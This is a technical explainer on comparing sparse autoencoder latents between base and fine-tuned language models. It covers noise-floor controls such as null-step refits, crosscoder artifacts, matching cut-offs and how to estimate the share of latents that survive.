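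These results suggest that judging new dictionaries by their reconstruction can be misleading. If researchers train one dictionary on the source model and another on the target, and stop both as soon as reconstruction levels off, most of the latents may fail to match even if the models are identical.

### Neighbour crowding

Training dozens of dictionaries to find the stable latents is expensive. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single dictionary contains much of the information needed to predict them. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the ten closest directions in the same dictionary. If D(i) is the set of those ten neighbours and d_i is latent i's decoder direction, scaled to length one, then

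$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in D(i)} d_i \cdot d_j$$

The researchers trained three TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if both of the other dictionaries had a match for it with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Crowding alone separated stable latents from unstable ones with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing rate. Combining six measures, including these two, raised the AUC to 0.87. The same combination had an AUC of 0.77 on GPT-2 after the researchers rescaled the measures.

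Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. This could be because a crowded region always contains some direction close enough to count as a match, even if it belongs to another feature. To test this, they compared when matched latents fire. The median activation similarity was 0.90 between a stable latent and its match, but at most 0.03 between the latent and its second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches seem genuine.

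The 0.90 figure is also a noise floor for activation similarity. In the quantization study, Duan counted a latent as surviving only if its activation similarity was above 0.9. That cut-off suits a frozen dictionary, but with separately trained dictionaries, about half of these stable latents would fail it even if the model had not changed.

Someone planning to train a new dictionary for a target model could use crowding to choose which source latents to look for, because a missing crowded latent is better evidence that the model changed than a missing isolated one. But all of these dictionaries were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match. Lim and colleagues also tested only TopK dictionaries, and none of their models had been fine-tuned.

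### The null step

A refitted dictionary should have a much lower noise floor than a new one, though not zero. Researchers who follow a model through training often refit the dictionary at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one, and treat a turn in a latent's decoder direction as a change in the model, but some of that turn may come from the extra training alone. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) trains SAEs across checkpoints and argues that noise is lower because activations change gradually from one checkpoint to the next.

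A null step measures this effect directly. Researchers refit the base dictionary on activations from the unchanged base model, using the same recipe as for the fine-tuned model, so any drift must come from retraining the dictionary. The name comes from *Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous paper under double-blind review. Its data and code are in *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, which contains 112 dictionaries from five fine-tuning runs, refitted at four layers, plus about a dozen null refits for each layer.

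For a JumpReLU dictionary at layer 18, the collection reports a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for frozen latents. It doesn't define this share. Given the control's purpose, it is most likely the drift in the null step divided by the drift in the refits on fine-tuned checkpoints. For example, if the average drift was 0.100 after fine-tuning, it would have been 0.095 had the model not changed. The share is not the percentage of latents that drifted or survived.

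The correction is needed because a latent that never fires during refitting gets almost no training signal, so its direction stays where it was and lowers the average drift. Without the correction, the null step's share would be slightly too high, at 95.1% instead of 91.3%. If the correction divides each average by the fraction of latents that could move, then about 4% fewer latents could move in the refits on fine-tuned checkpoints than in the null step.

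On this reading, nearly all the average drift would have appeared without fine-tuning. That is strong evidence against interpreting raw drift as a change in the model, though the figures come from one layer and one kind of dictionary. Fine-tuning could also have changed a few latents a lot without moving the average much. The repeated runs cover only dictionary training, not fine-tuning.

The data used for refitting can also change the latents. In 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a method that refits a dictionary separately on the fine-tuning data and on the fine-tuned model, to distinguish their effects. If the target's dictionary was refitted on chat text, the null step should use the same chat text with the base model. Otherwise, an effect of the data would look like a change in the model.

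### Why refitted dictionaries can agree closely

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the null step. The team refitted Gemma Scope dictionaries on activations from PaliGemma 2, which combines Gemma 2 with a vision encoder, using the text tokens from 50,000 image-question pairs. They did this twice at eight layers, changing only the seed and the order of the data. Latents with the same number in the two refits had an average decoder cosine of 0.93, and 84% had a cosine of at least 0.9. Only 0.44% of latents, about 72 of 16,384 per layer, had their best match at a different number.

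The two results can both be true because Batra and colleagues compared one refit with another, while the null step compares a refit with the dictionary it started from. Suppose a latent's direction is at 0 degrees in the base dictionary, and two refits turn it to 28 and 32 degrees. The cosine between the refits is 0.998, but their cosines with the original are only 0.88 and 0.85. A null step would show whether the shared turn of about 30 degrees comes from the new model or from retraining, which the agreement between refits doesn't show.

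This affects how Batra and colleagues identify the latents that multimodal training changed. One of their criteria is that a latent's cosine with the base dictionary is in the lowest quarter, which for PaliGemma 2 means below about 0.88. Without a null step, it is unclear how many latents would fall below 0.88 after refitting on the original Gemma 2. Differences between seeds are less of a concern for the ten latents they report individually, whose cosine between the two refits averages 0.98, but refitting alone could still have moved these latents the same way both times.

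The two PaliGemma refits also began with identical weights, so their cosines were all 1 before training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show how much a shared start can contribute to such agreement. They examined archetypal SAEs, which restrict decoder directions to weighted averages of representative data points, and which earlier work had reported to be unusually stable across seeds. In that work, every run had started with the same decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of dictionaries on Pythia-160M with and without the shared start and measured the average cosine distance between matched latents, for which 0 means identical directions:

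| Dictionary | Distance between two runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 91% |

Initializing ordinary dictionaries identically reduced the distance between them by 44% and made them more alike than the archetypal ones. In a separate test, Brzozowski and Chung initialized both kinds randomly and tracked them over 50 million tokens. The distance to the nearest latent in the other dictionary fell to about 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries, but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones. Agreement between runs is evidence that the data determine the latents if the runs began far apart, but if they began together, it may only show that they didn't have time to separate.

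A shared start is still useful for reusing labels, because it keeps the latents' numbering intact and their directions close to the old ones. But the resulting agreement is not evidence that both models contain the same features.

A large average activation can also inflate cosine similarity by making unrelated directions point partly the same way. In Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.36 between the centres of activation clusters, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. Dictionaries whose decoder directions start at such centres can therefore look alike even when their latents are unrelated.

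### A control for each check

Mapped transfer needs a control that tests the maps without changing the model. Researchers can map the source model's activations to the target's space and back, apply the original dictionary, and compare the resulting latents with those from the original activations. Any difference must come from the maps. This test may miss errors that cancel out on the way back, so it helps to train a second pair of maps on different text and check whether the same latents fail in the target.

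The controls below work best when researchers keep everything else the same, including the text, the sequence length and the type of processor.

| Check or method | Control |
|---|---|
| Firing rates | Differences between reruns of the fine-tuning; resampling whole documents |
| Dead and dense latents | Number that appear or disappear between reruns; a second text sample |
| Overlap of firing texts and activation similarity | The same measures between reruns, separately for each corpus |
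| Explanation scores | The old explanation on new passages from the source model, and a shuffled explanation |
| Any check after mapping | Source activations mapped to the target and back; a second pair of maps |
| Any check after refitting | A null step with the same data, recipe and number of tokens |
| Any check with a new dictionary | Two dictionaries with different seeds on the source model; random dictionaries for cosines |

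## If a latent fires in new contexts, has it changed its meaning?

A latent that fires in new contexts hasn't necessarily changed its meaning, because a fine-tuned model can use an old feature in new places. For example, a latent labelled "apologies" might fire on apologetic sentences in a base model. In the chat version, it might also fire at the end of a request for bomb-making instructions, just before the model answers "I'm sorry, but I can't help". On one reading, the latent still represents an apology, which the chat model now prepares before writing it. The label would then still be correct, and the new firing would show a change in how the model uses the feature.

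On the other reading, the label is now wrong. The request contains no apology, so anyone using the latent to find apologies would get a false positive. The chat model may have learned a separate refusal feature that the old dictionary lacks, and that feature's direction may be close enough to the "apologies" direction to make the latent fire.

The two sides disagree partly about whether a label describes a direction or the texts that activate it. They also disagree about whether the model represents the old and new triggers as the same thing, which is a factual question.

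### The evidence for reuse

Galichin and colleagues argue for the first reading. They propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate, and call this feature drift. They cite earlier studies in which features for toxicity and backtracking already existed in base models.

They compared the base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each base model, they trained TopK dictionaries at three depths, with 65,536 latents of which 100 can be active. Moving from web text to chat text raised unexplained variance by about 5% even in the base model, and switching to the chat model added only 2–3%. Compared with dictionaries trained on the chat models, the frozen ones were about 9% worse. (The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.)

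To test whether the frozen dictionaries worked only because the two models' activations were similar, the researchers ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them, the researchers calculated two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\,\hat{x}_{chat})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\,x_{base})}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A_{base}\cap A_{chat}|}{|A_{base}\cup A_{chat}|}$$

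The explained ratio (ER) divides the dictionary's reconstruction error on the chat activation by the distance between the two models' activations. If the ER is below 1, the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio (IR) compares the sets of latents active on one token in each model, unlike firing-set overlap, which is measured for one latent across many tokens.

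The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio between 0.1 and 0.5. Galichin and colleagues reason that if the intersection ratio is low, either the dictionary represents the chat model poorly or the chat model uses different latents. Because reconstruction is good, they conclude that fine-tuning has reallocated the latents.

### Problems with the explained ratio

An explained ratio below 1 is easy to achieve on these tokens, because the researchers chose them for the large distance between the models. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, with c above zero, then

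$$\|x_{chat}-x_{base}\|^2 \;\ge\; (1-c^2)\,\|x_{chat}\|^2$$

At a cosine of 0.9, the right-hand side is 19% of the chat activation's squared length, and it is larger at lower cosines. Any dictionary whose squared error is below that 19% gets a ratio below 1 at cosines of 0.9 or lower. The partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left only about 21% of the variance unexplained, so they might pass too.

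The ratio also doesn't rule out poor representation. If the two activations have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.7, the squared distance between them is 60% of their squared length, so a ratio of 0.7 would leave 42% of the squared length unexplained. The overall figure of 7–9% doesn't rule it out either, because it is an average over all tokens. If reconstruction were 40 percentage points worse on 15% of tokens, the average would rise by only 6 points.

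### How much overlap would an untargeted shift leave?

Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the activations had changed a lot. A fairer baseline for the intersection ratio is therefore the ratio produced by a shift of the same size that isn't biased toward any latent, rather than the ratio of exactly 1 that an unchanged model has on the same tokens.

The normal-distribution estimate applied earlier to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* works here too. With 100 of 65,536 latents active, the cut is about 2.96 standard deviations above the mean. If q is the chance that a latent above the cut in the base model is also above it in the chat model, the expected overlap is about q/(2 − q):

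| Cosine between activations | Active latents that stay active | Expected intersection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 46% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.10 |

For cosines of 0.7 to 0.9, this calculation gives overlaps within the measured range of 0.1 to 0.5, so low overlap can occur without any systematic reallocation. The calculation may underestimate the overlap, because some features in real activations are far above the cut. It shows that the intersection ratio can't distinguish random movement of activations from systematic movement, not that fine-tuning moved them at random. A random-vector control would again give a better baseline.

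Latents just above the cut contribute most to this effect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured it in GPT-2 without changing the model. They paraphrased texts and checked which active latents stayed active. Of the latents closest to the cut, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One latent ranked 128th, the last active rank with K = 128, and fell to 155th when the sentence was paraphrased without changing its content.

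Raising K made this worse. Among latents that were active on 0.5–5% of the sample, the share that survived a paraphrase fell from 65% at K = 32 to 50% at K = 128, while the number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Galichin and colleagues used K = 100, near the upper end of that range. Paraphrasing differs from fine-tuning because it changes the words. Huang and colleagues also averaged activations over each text before encoding them. The effect varies by model too. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 93% of latents in the same activity range survived at K = 128.

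*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that in a TopK dictionary, each newly active latent pushes another out. If 20 latents for conversational style became active on every token of the chat model, they would displace 20 others and lower the overlap to 80/120, or 0.67.

The intersection ratio would be more informative if researchers reported it separately for latents far above the cut. A low ratio among those latents would be much better evidence of reallocation.

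Which latents change can mislead in the same way. Duan compared the latents whose activation similarity fell below 0.9 after Gemma 2 2B's weights were rounded to 6 bits with those that fell below 0.9 after 16% of the weights were removed. The overlap was 0.79, which is almost the highest value possible because pruning affected more latents. Nearly every latent that failed after rounding also failed after pruning, and these were mostly latents with weak signals. Before interpreting a list of latents changed by fine-tuning as a record of what the model learned, researchers should check it against a list of latents that fail after rounding or pruning.

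### The refusal latents

Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal, at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded latent activations at the last token before the response, on harmful instructions and on ordinary ones. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation on ordinary instructions from its average on harmful ones, then listed the 64 latents with the largest differences in each model. The two lists shared 5 latents. Two random lists would share 0.06 latents on average, so the lists are related, but most latents on each list are not on the other.

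Earlier work found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. The researchers calculated this direction as the difference between the chat model's average activations on the two kinds of instructions, then approximated it with a non-negative weighted sum of each set's 64 decoder directions. The chat model's set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the base model's set reached 0.34. Squaring these gives the share of the direction's squared length that each set accounted for, about 26% and 12%. Interventions on the chat model supported a causal role for its set.

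These results make reuse plausible, but the prompt format changed along with the model. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, which adds special tokens marking whose turn it is, and the researchers recorded activations at the template's last token. The base model received the instruction followed by a line break, where they recorded its activations. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that, within a single model, changing a prompt's context or wrapper alters the active latents more than small local edits do. Subtracting the activations for ordinary instructions removes latents that respond only to the template, but not the template's influence on how the model processes a harmful request. Testing both models with both formats would separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

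The chat model's set also had an advantage in matching the refusal direction r. Each chat activation is roughly the sum of its active latents' decoder directions, so apart from reconstruction error,

$$r \approx W_{dec}\,\big(E_{harmful}[f]-E_{ordinary}[f]\big)$$

The chat model's 64 latents are those with the largest positive entries in the brackets, so they are large terms in a sum that approximates r by construction, whatever they mean. The base model's latents don't have this advantage because they come from another model's activations. Comparing each set with a direction calculated from its own model would be fairer.

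The lists don't show how strongly the chat model's latents respond in the base model, since a latent ranked 65th there would count as absent. The paper also doesn't give the latents' labels. For one of the 59 latents found only in the chat model's list, an old label of "threats of violence" may cover harmful requests well, but "cooking" would not, whether or not the latent takes part in refusal.

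### Crosscoders and features that seem new

A frozen dictionary has no latent for a feature that appeared only during fine-tuning, so it can describe the change only in terms of old latents. This favours the reuse reading. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. Each latent j has one activation, calculated from both models' activations on the same token, but a separate decoder direction for each model:

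$$\hat{x}_{base}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base}+b^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}_{chat}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat}+b^{chat}$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by the relative lengths of their two directions:

$$\Delta_{norm}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d^{chat}\|-\|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{chat}\|,\,\|d^{base}\|)}+1\right)$$

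A value near 0 indicates a base-only latent, near 0.5 a shared one, and near 1 a chat-only one.

Lindsey and colleagues (2024, Transformer Circuits Thread) trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents. This suggested that fine-tuning had added some features and removed others, although the researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way in these cases. The results offer some support for both readings.

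The exclusive latents are weaker evidence of new features than they first appeared. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the usual training penalty can make a shared feature look new. The penalty for each active latent is its activation times the sum of its two directions' lengths. If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, which they call complete shrinkage.

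The second artifact, latent decoupling, bears directly on reuse. Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction, of length 1, with strength 5. The chat model also uses the direction on harmful requests, again with strength 5. The crosscoder can describe this in two ways:

| Latents learned | Penalty on apologies | Penalty on harmful requests | Active latents on apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
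| A shared latent for apologies and a chat-only latent for harmful requests | 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 | 5 | 1 |
| A base-only latent for apologies and a chat-only latent for both | 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 | 5 | 2 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations exactly and have the same penalty, so training does not favour the first over the second. The second makes a concept that both models share look like one feature lost and another gained. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size favours the first description. Minder and colleagues used such a rule, BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens.

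### Latent scaling

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent's activations f_i and chat direction d, and finds the multiplier β that best fits another set of vectors y_i on the same tokens. Minimizing the squared error gives

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d\cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2\sum_i f_i^2}$$

They fit β to the crosscoder's reconstructions of both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A high ratio means other latents already represent the same thing in the base model, which indicates decoupling. They then do the same with the reconstruction errors, after adding the latent's own contribution back to the chat error. A high ratio here means the base model contains the feature but the crosscoder left it out, which indicates shrinkage. A latent counts as chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.5 and the second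 is below 0.2.

Suppose that apologies and harmful requests are equally common in the example. The chat-only latent in the second description then has a β of 1 for the chat reconstruction. Its β for the base reconstruction is 0.5, because the direction is present on only half of the tokens. The first ratio is therefore 0.5, and the latent narrowly fails.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the usual penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, including ones that respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and various triggers for refusal. But 40% of its chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, which are common in chat training and rare elsewhere.

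Passing the latent scaling test does not establish that a feature is new. In the first description, the chat-only latent for harmful requests has a ratio of 0 because the base model doesn't use the direction on those requests. The latent passes even though the base model already uses the same direction for apologies. Latent scaling tests for the feature only on the same tokens, so it can't settle the dispute over whether the base model has the feature anywhere. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate new latents from old ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

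In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found the same ambiguity in artificial data. They gave two simulated models a common pool of features but varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder represented it as exclusive to one model, and each model had a similar number of these exclusive features. Anthropic's real models had also shown nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so a change of context may explain some of them.

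Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. Training favors a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one, so a crosscoder can miss features exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares models whose architectures differ more and finds that some latents classed as shared have opposite directions in the two models. Δ_norm can't detect this because it measures only length.

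Jacob and Santiago, in *SAE on activation differences*, call the line between shared and exclusive latents blurry and avoid drawing it. They train a dictionary on the chat activation minus the base activation, so its latents describe changes directly. This doesn't settle the dispute either, but it suggests comparing each direction of change with the old latents' decoder directions. If one closely matches, the model may be reusing that old latent's feature.

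### Observations that would separate the readings

The most direct test is whether the old explanation fits the new contexts. Researchers can collect passages on which the latent fires in the target model but not in the source model, and score the source explanation on only these passages. They should compare this score with the score on source passages of similar activation strength, because weak activations are harder to interpret even in an unchanged model. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports up to 20% higher accuracy on the strongest tenth of a latent's activations than on the weakest. If the new activations are mostly weak, a poor score may reflect their strength rather than a change in meaning.

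Researchers should also check whether the old triggers still work. A latent that fires on apologies as reliably as before, and now on harmful requests as well, has broadened. If it no longer fires on apologies, the case for a changed meaning is much stronger. (In a TopK dictionary, this means checking the values before the cut.)

These two tests can't rule out a feature missing from the autoencoder. Suppose the "apologies" latent has encoder and decoder direction (1, 0) and no bias. If the chat model reuses the apologies feature on harmful requests, the activation on those requests might be (4, 0), which the latent reconstructs exactly. If the model has learned a refusal feature along (0.8, 0.6), the activation might be (4, 3). The latent still fires at 4, but the reconstruction leaves an error of (0, 3). An error that points in the same direction on most of the new triggers would suggest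 a missing feature. A small error is less informative, because other latents may have reconstructed what this one missed.

A dictionary trained on the target model can test this further if it has either one latent for both the old and new triggers or a separate latent for each. Latents are easier to follow in a refitted dictionary, but a dictionary trained from scratch is less tied to the old latents. However, dictionaries trained from scratch vary with the random seed, so a missing match is weak evidence.

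The combinations below point to different readings:

| Old explanation covers new triggers | Old triggers still work | Latents in the target's own dictionary | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One for old and new triggers | Reuse, and the label stands |
| No | Yes | One for old and new triggers | Reuse, but the label is too narrow |
| No | Yes | Separate ones for old and new triggers | The old latent stands in for a missing feature |
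| No | No | One for the new triggers only | Changed meaning |

In the second row, the two sides can both be right. The model may treat an apology and a request it is about to refuse as the same thing, but the label "apologies" would still mislead anyone who used it to search for text.

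## How many latents must survive for it to be the same feature set?

No accepted threshold exists. Researchers use several cut-offs to decide whether two latents match, most often a decoder cosine of 0.7, but no published work appears to specify what share of latents must match for two dictionaries to count as the same feature set. Song and colleagues argue that strong claims, such as those about safety, need a quantitative definition of sufficient stability, but they don't propose one. Their reported average cosine of 0.80 between dictionaries with different random seeds shows what is attainable but isn't a threshold. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also reports only an average, the mean cosine between each latent and its closest counterpart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, describes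 the field's standards as still evolving.

An average cosine similarity can't replace a survival rate. If every latent had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with its match, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. If 60% had a similarity of 1 and 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would still be 0.80, but only 60% would pass.

### Where the cut-offs come from

| Measure | Cut-off | Source | What the cut-off separates |
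|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma Scope | *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | Latents that add information to a smaller dictionary from those that repeat it |
| Encoder and decoder cosine | 0.7 | Paulo and Belrose | Latents that two random seeds share from those they don't |
| Decoder cosine | 0.7 | Gerasimov and colleagues; Lim and colleagues | Latents that reappear with another seed from those that don't |
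| Activation similarity | 0.8 | *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* | Latents that transferred well from the rest |
| Activation similarity | 0.9 | Duan; *How Small Can We Go?* | Latents that survived compression, or that have a match in another dictionary, from the rest |

The 0.7 in the first row comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes, not from testing transfer. The researchers took latents from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents and added them one at a time to a dictionary with 768. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, while those above it tended to worsen reconstruction by duplicating existing latents. For Gemma Scope, they chose 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues took 0.7 from this work, and Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov's paper.

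Paulo and Belrose give a more relevant reason for a cut-off of 0.7. The cosines between their matched latents form two peaks, one high and one low, so a cut-off between them can move a little without reclassifying many latents. They also list five pairs of explanations, which agree at cosines of 0.75 and 0.97 and disagree at 0.44 and below. But they looked for pairs in which both explanations scored well above 0.7, and pairs in which one scored well and the other badly below it, so the list can't confirm that 0.7 is the right cut-off.

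Song and colleagues tested meaning more systematically by having a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched latents were. The average rating was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with cosines between 0.58 and 1, and 4.1 for pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58. Pairs with higher cosines are clearly closer in meaning, but the top group covers too wide a range to show whether anything changes at 0.7.

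A cosine threshold of 0.7 lets quite different directions count as the same, but it is far above what chance would produce. Two directions with that cosine are 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other preserves only 49% of its squared length. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14.

The choice of cut-off can decide the result. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial data with 256 known features and used a cosine cut-off of 0.95. In one setting, 3.6% of the features had a match. The median best cosine was 0.71, so roughly half the features would have matched at a cut-off of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the cut-off lowered the share of stable latents but did not change the ranking of the different kinds of dictionary. Comparisons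 between dictionaries are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Studies that use the same cut-off can also count matches differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents with any match above 0.7 and the smaller share for which the encoder and decoder also give the same match. It uses absolute cosines, so two latents that point in exactly opposite directions would count as a perfect match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes for a Gemini model and finds that 49–73% of latents persist in the larger ones at a cosine of 0.7. Replacing the smaller dictionaries with versions that allow 128 active latents per token, instead of 32 or 64, lowered the range to 39–59% for the same model.

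Two latents can also pass one kind of cut-off and fail another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have decoder directions at right angles. This is possible even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

### Sampling 400 latents

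Suppose a team refits a base model's dictionary of 65,536 latents to the chat version and wants to know how many latents survived. It sets four requirements for each latent:

1. Its firing rate has changed by less than a factor of two.
2. It is neither dead nor newly dense.
3. Its activation similarity is at least 0.8.
4. The detection score of its old explanation has fallen by no more than 0.1.

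The explanation check is impractical to run on every latent, so the team tests a sample. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies automated explanations, aims for about 250 active latents per experiment. The researchers reached that number by drawing 300 latents for Pythia-160M, but they had to draw 2,000 for Apertus-8B because most never fired strongly enough to count as active. A survival rate among active latents would describe only about an eighth of the Apertus-8B dictionary. The team should therefore state which latents its rate covers and choose them using only the source model, because excluding latents that died in the target would remove some of the failures it is looking for.

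In this example, the team takes all latents that fire in the source model, sorts them by firing rate, divides them into four equal groups and draws 100 at random from each:

| Firing rate in source | Pass activation similarity | Pass all four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 55 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Second quarter | 75 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Third quarter | 82 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Highest quarter | 88 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
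| All | 300 of 400 | 280 of 400 |

On activation similarity alone, the survival rate is 75%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

so the 95% interval is about 4 percentage points either way. The intervals for single groups are wider, at about 10 points either way for the lowest quarter.

Sampling by firing rate guarantees that rare latents appear in the sample, but quarters may still be too coarse. In a Pythia-160M dictionary, Song and colleagues found only 127 latents, out of about 16,000, that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens. Their average cosine across seeds was 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents. A random sample of 400 would contain about three of the 127. A team that cares about such latents can draw more of them, and then has to weight each group's pass rate by the group's share of the dictionary. If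 group g contains N_g of the N latents and a share p_g of its sample passes, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,p_g$$

### Correcting for imperfect checks

Requiring all four checks lowers the rate from 75% to 70%, but some of the latents that fail may be sound. If a sound latent passes each check 95% of the time, and errors on different checks are independent, it passes all four with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, so about 19% of sound latents would fail at least one check.

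The checks are unlikely to err independently, since a latent that seems dead on a small sample fails both the first and the second. If all the errors fell on the same latents, only 5% of sound latents would fail. The team can measure the actual failure rate with a null step, in which it refits the dictionary on the unchanged base model and runs the same four checks. Suppose 360 of the 400 latents (90%) pass.

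Some latents whose meaning has changed will also pass by chance. To estimate how many, the team shuffles the pairs, comparing each source latent with a different target latent. The two latents in each shuffled pair should have similar firing rates, since otherwise most pairs would fail the first check for that reason alone. *SharedSAE* used a similar control and found an activation similarity of about zero and no overlap among the 50 strongest examples. Assuming that 5% of shuffled pairs pass, or 20 of 400, is therefore cautious.

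Let π be the true share of latents that survived. If surviving latents pass with probability s and changed ones with probability c, the observed pass rate p is

$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi)\,c$$

and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{p-c}{s-c} = \frac{0.70-0.05}{0.90-0.05} \approx 0.76$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction makes the result less precise, because s and c are estimates too. If each comes from a separate sample of 400, the interval is about 6 points either way.

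The formula assumes that each latent has either survived or changed, and that the refit to the chat model adds as much noise as the null step did. It also assumes that changed latents pass as rarely as shuffled pairs, which is probably too optimistic. A latent that used to fire on commercial contracts and now fires on all legal text has changed, but it will pass more often than a shuffled pair would. If changed latents passed 30% of the time, the estimate would fall to 0.40/0.60, or 67%.

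In the null step, some latents fail because the checks are noisy and others because refitting changed them. The 76% corrects for both, so it estimates how many latents the change of model did not affect. To estimate how many old labels fit the refitted dictionary, one would correct only for noise in the checks, for instance by comparing the source dictionary with itself on two samples of text. If 95% of latents passed that control, the estimate would be 0.65/0.90, or 72%.

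### Counting latents or weighting them

The survival rate so far counts each latent equally, so it gives the chance that a label picked at random from the list belongs to a surviving latent. Someone who reads the labels active on a piece of text sees latents that fire often far more than rare ones, so a rate that weights each latent by how often it fires is more relevant to them.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a dictionary might have 50 common latents that each fire on 10% of tokens and 950 rare ones that each fire on 0.1%. The common latents would then produce an average of 5 firings per token, and the rare ones 0.95.

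| Surviving latents | Counted equally | Weighted by firing |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 common, 570 rare | 62% | 94% |
| 10 common, 903 rare | 91% | 32% |

With a pass mark of 80%, the first transfer fails if every latent counts equally but passes if latents are weighted by how often they fire. The second does the reverse. Both patterns are realistic, because rare latents are less stable when researchers retrain a dictionary, while pruning disrupted frequent latents more than rare ones in both studies that compared the two.

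Weighting by contribution to reconstruction can reverse the verdict again. A latent's energy is its average squared activation, multiplied by the squared length of its decoder direction:

$$w_j = E[f_j^2]\,\|d_j\|^2$$

If the rare latents fire ten times as strongly as the common ones, with decoder directions of equal length, they hold 95% of the energy. The energy-weighted rates are then 62% and 91%, the same as the plain counts. (Energy is only an approximate measure of contribution, because latents that fire together can partly add up or cancel out.)

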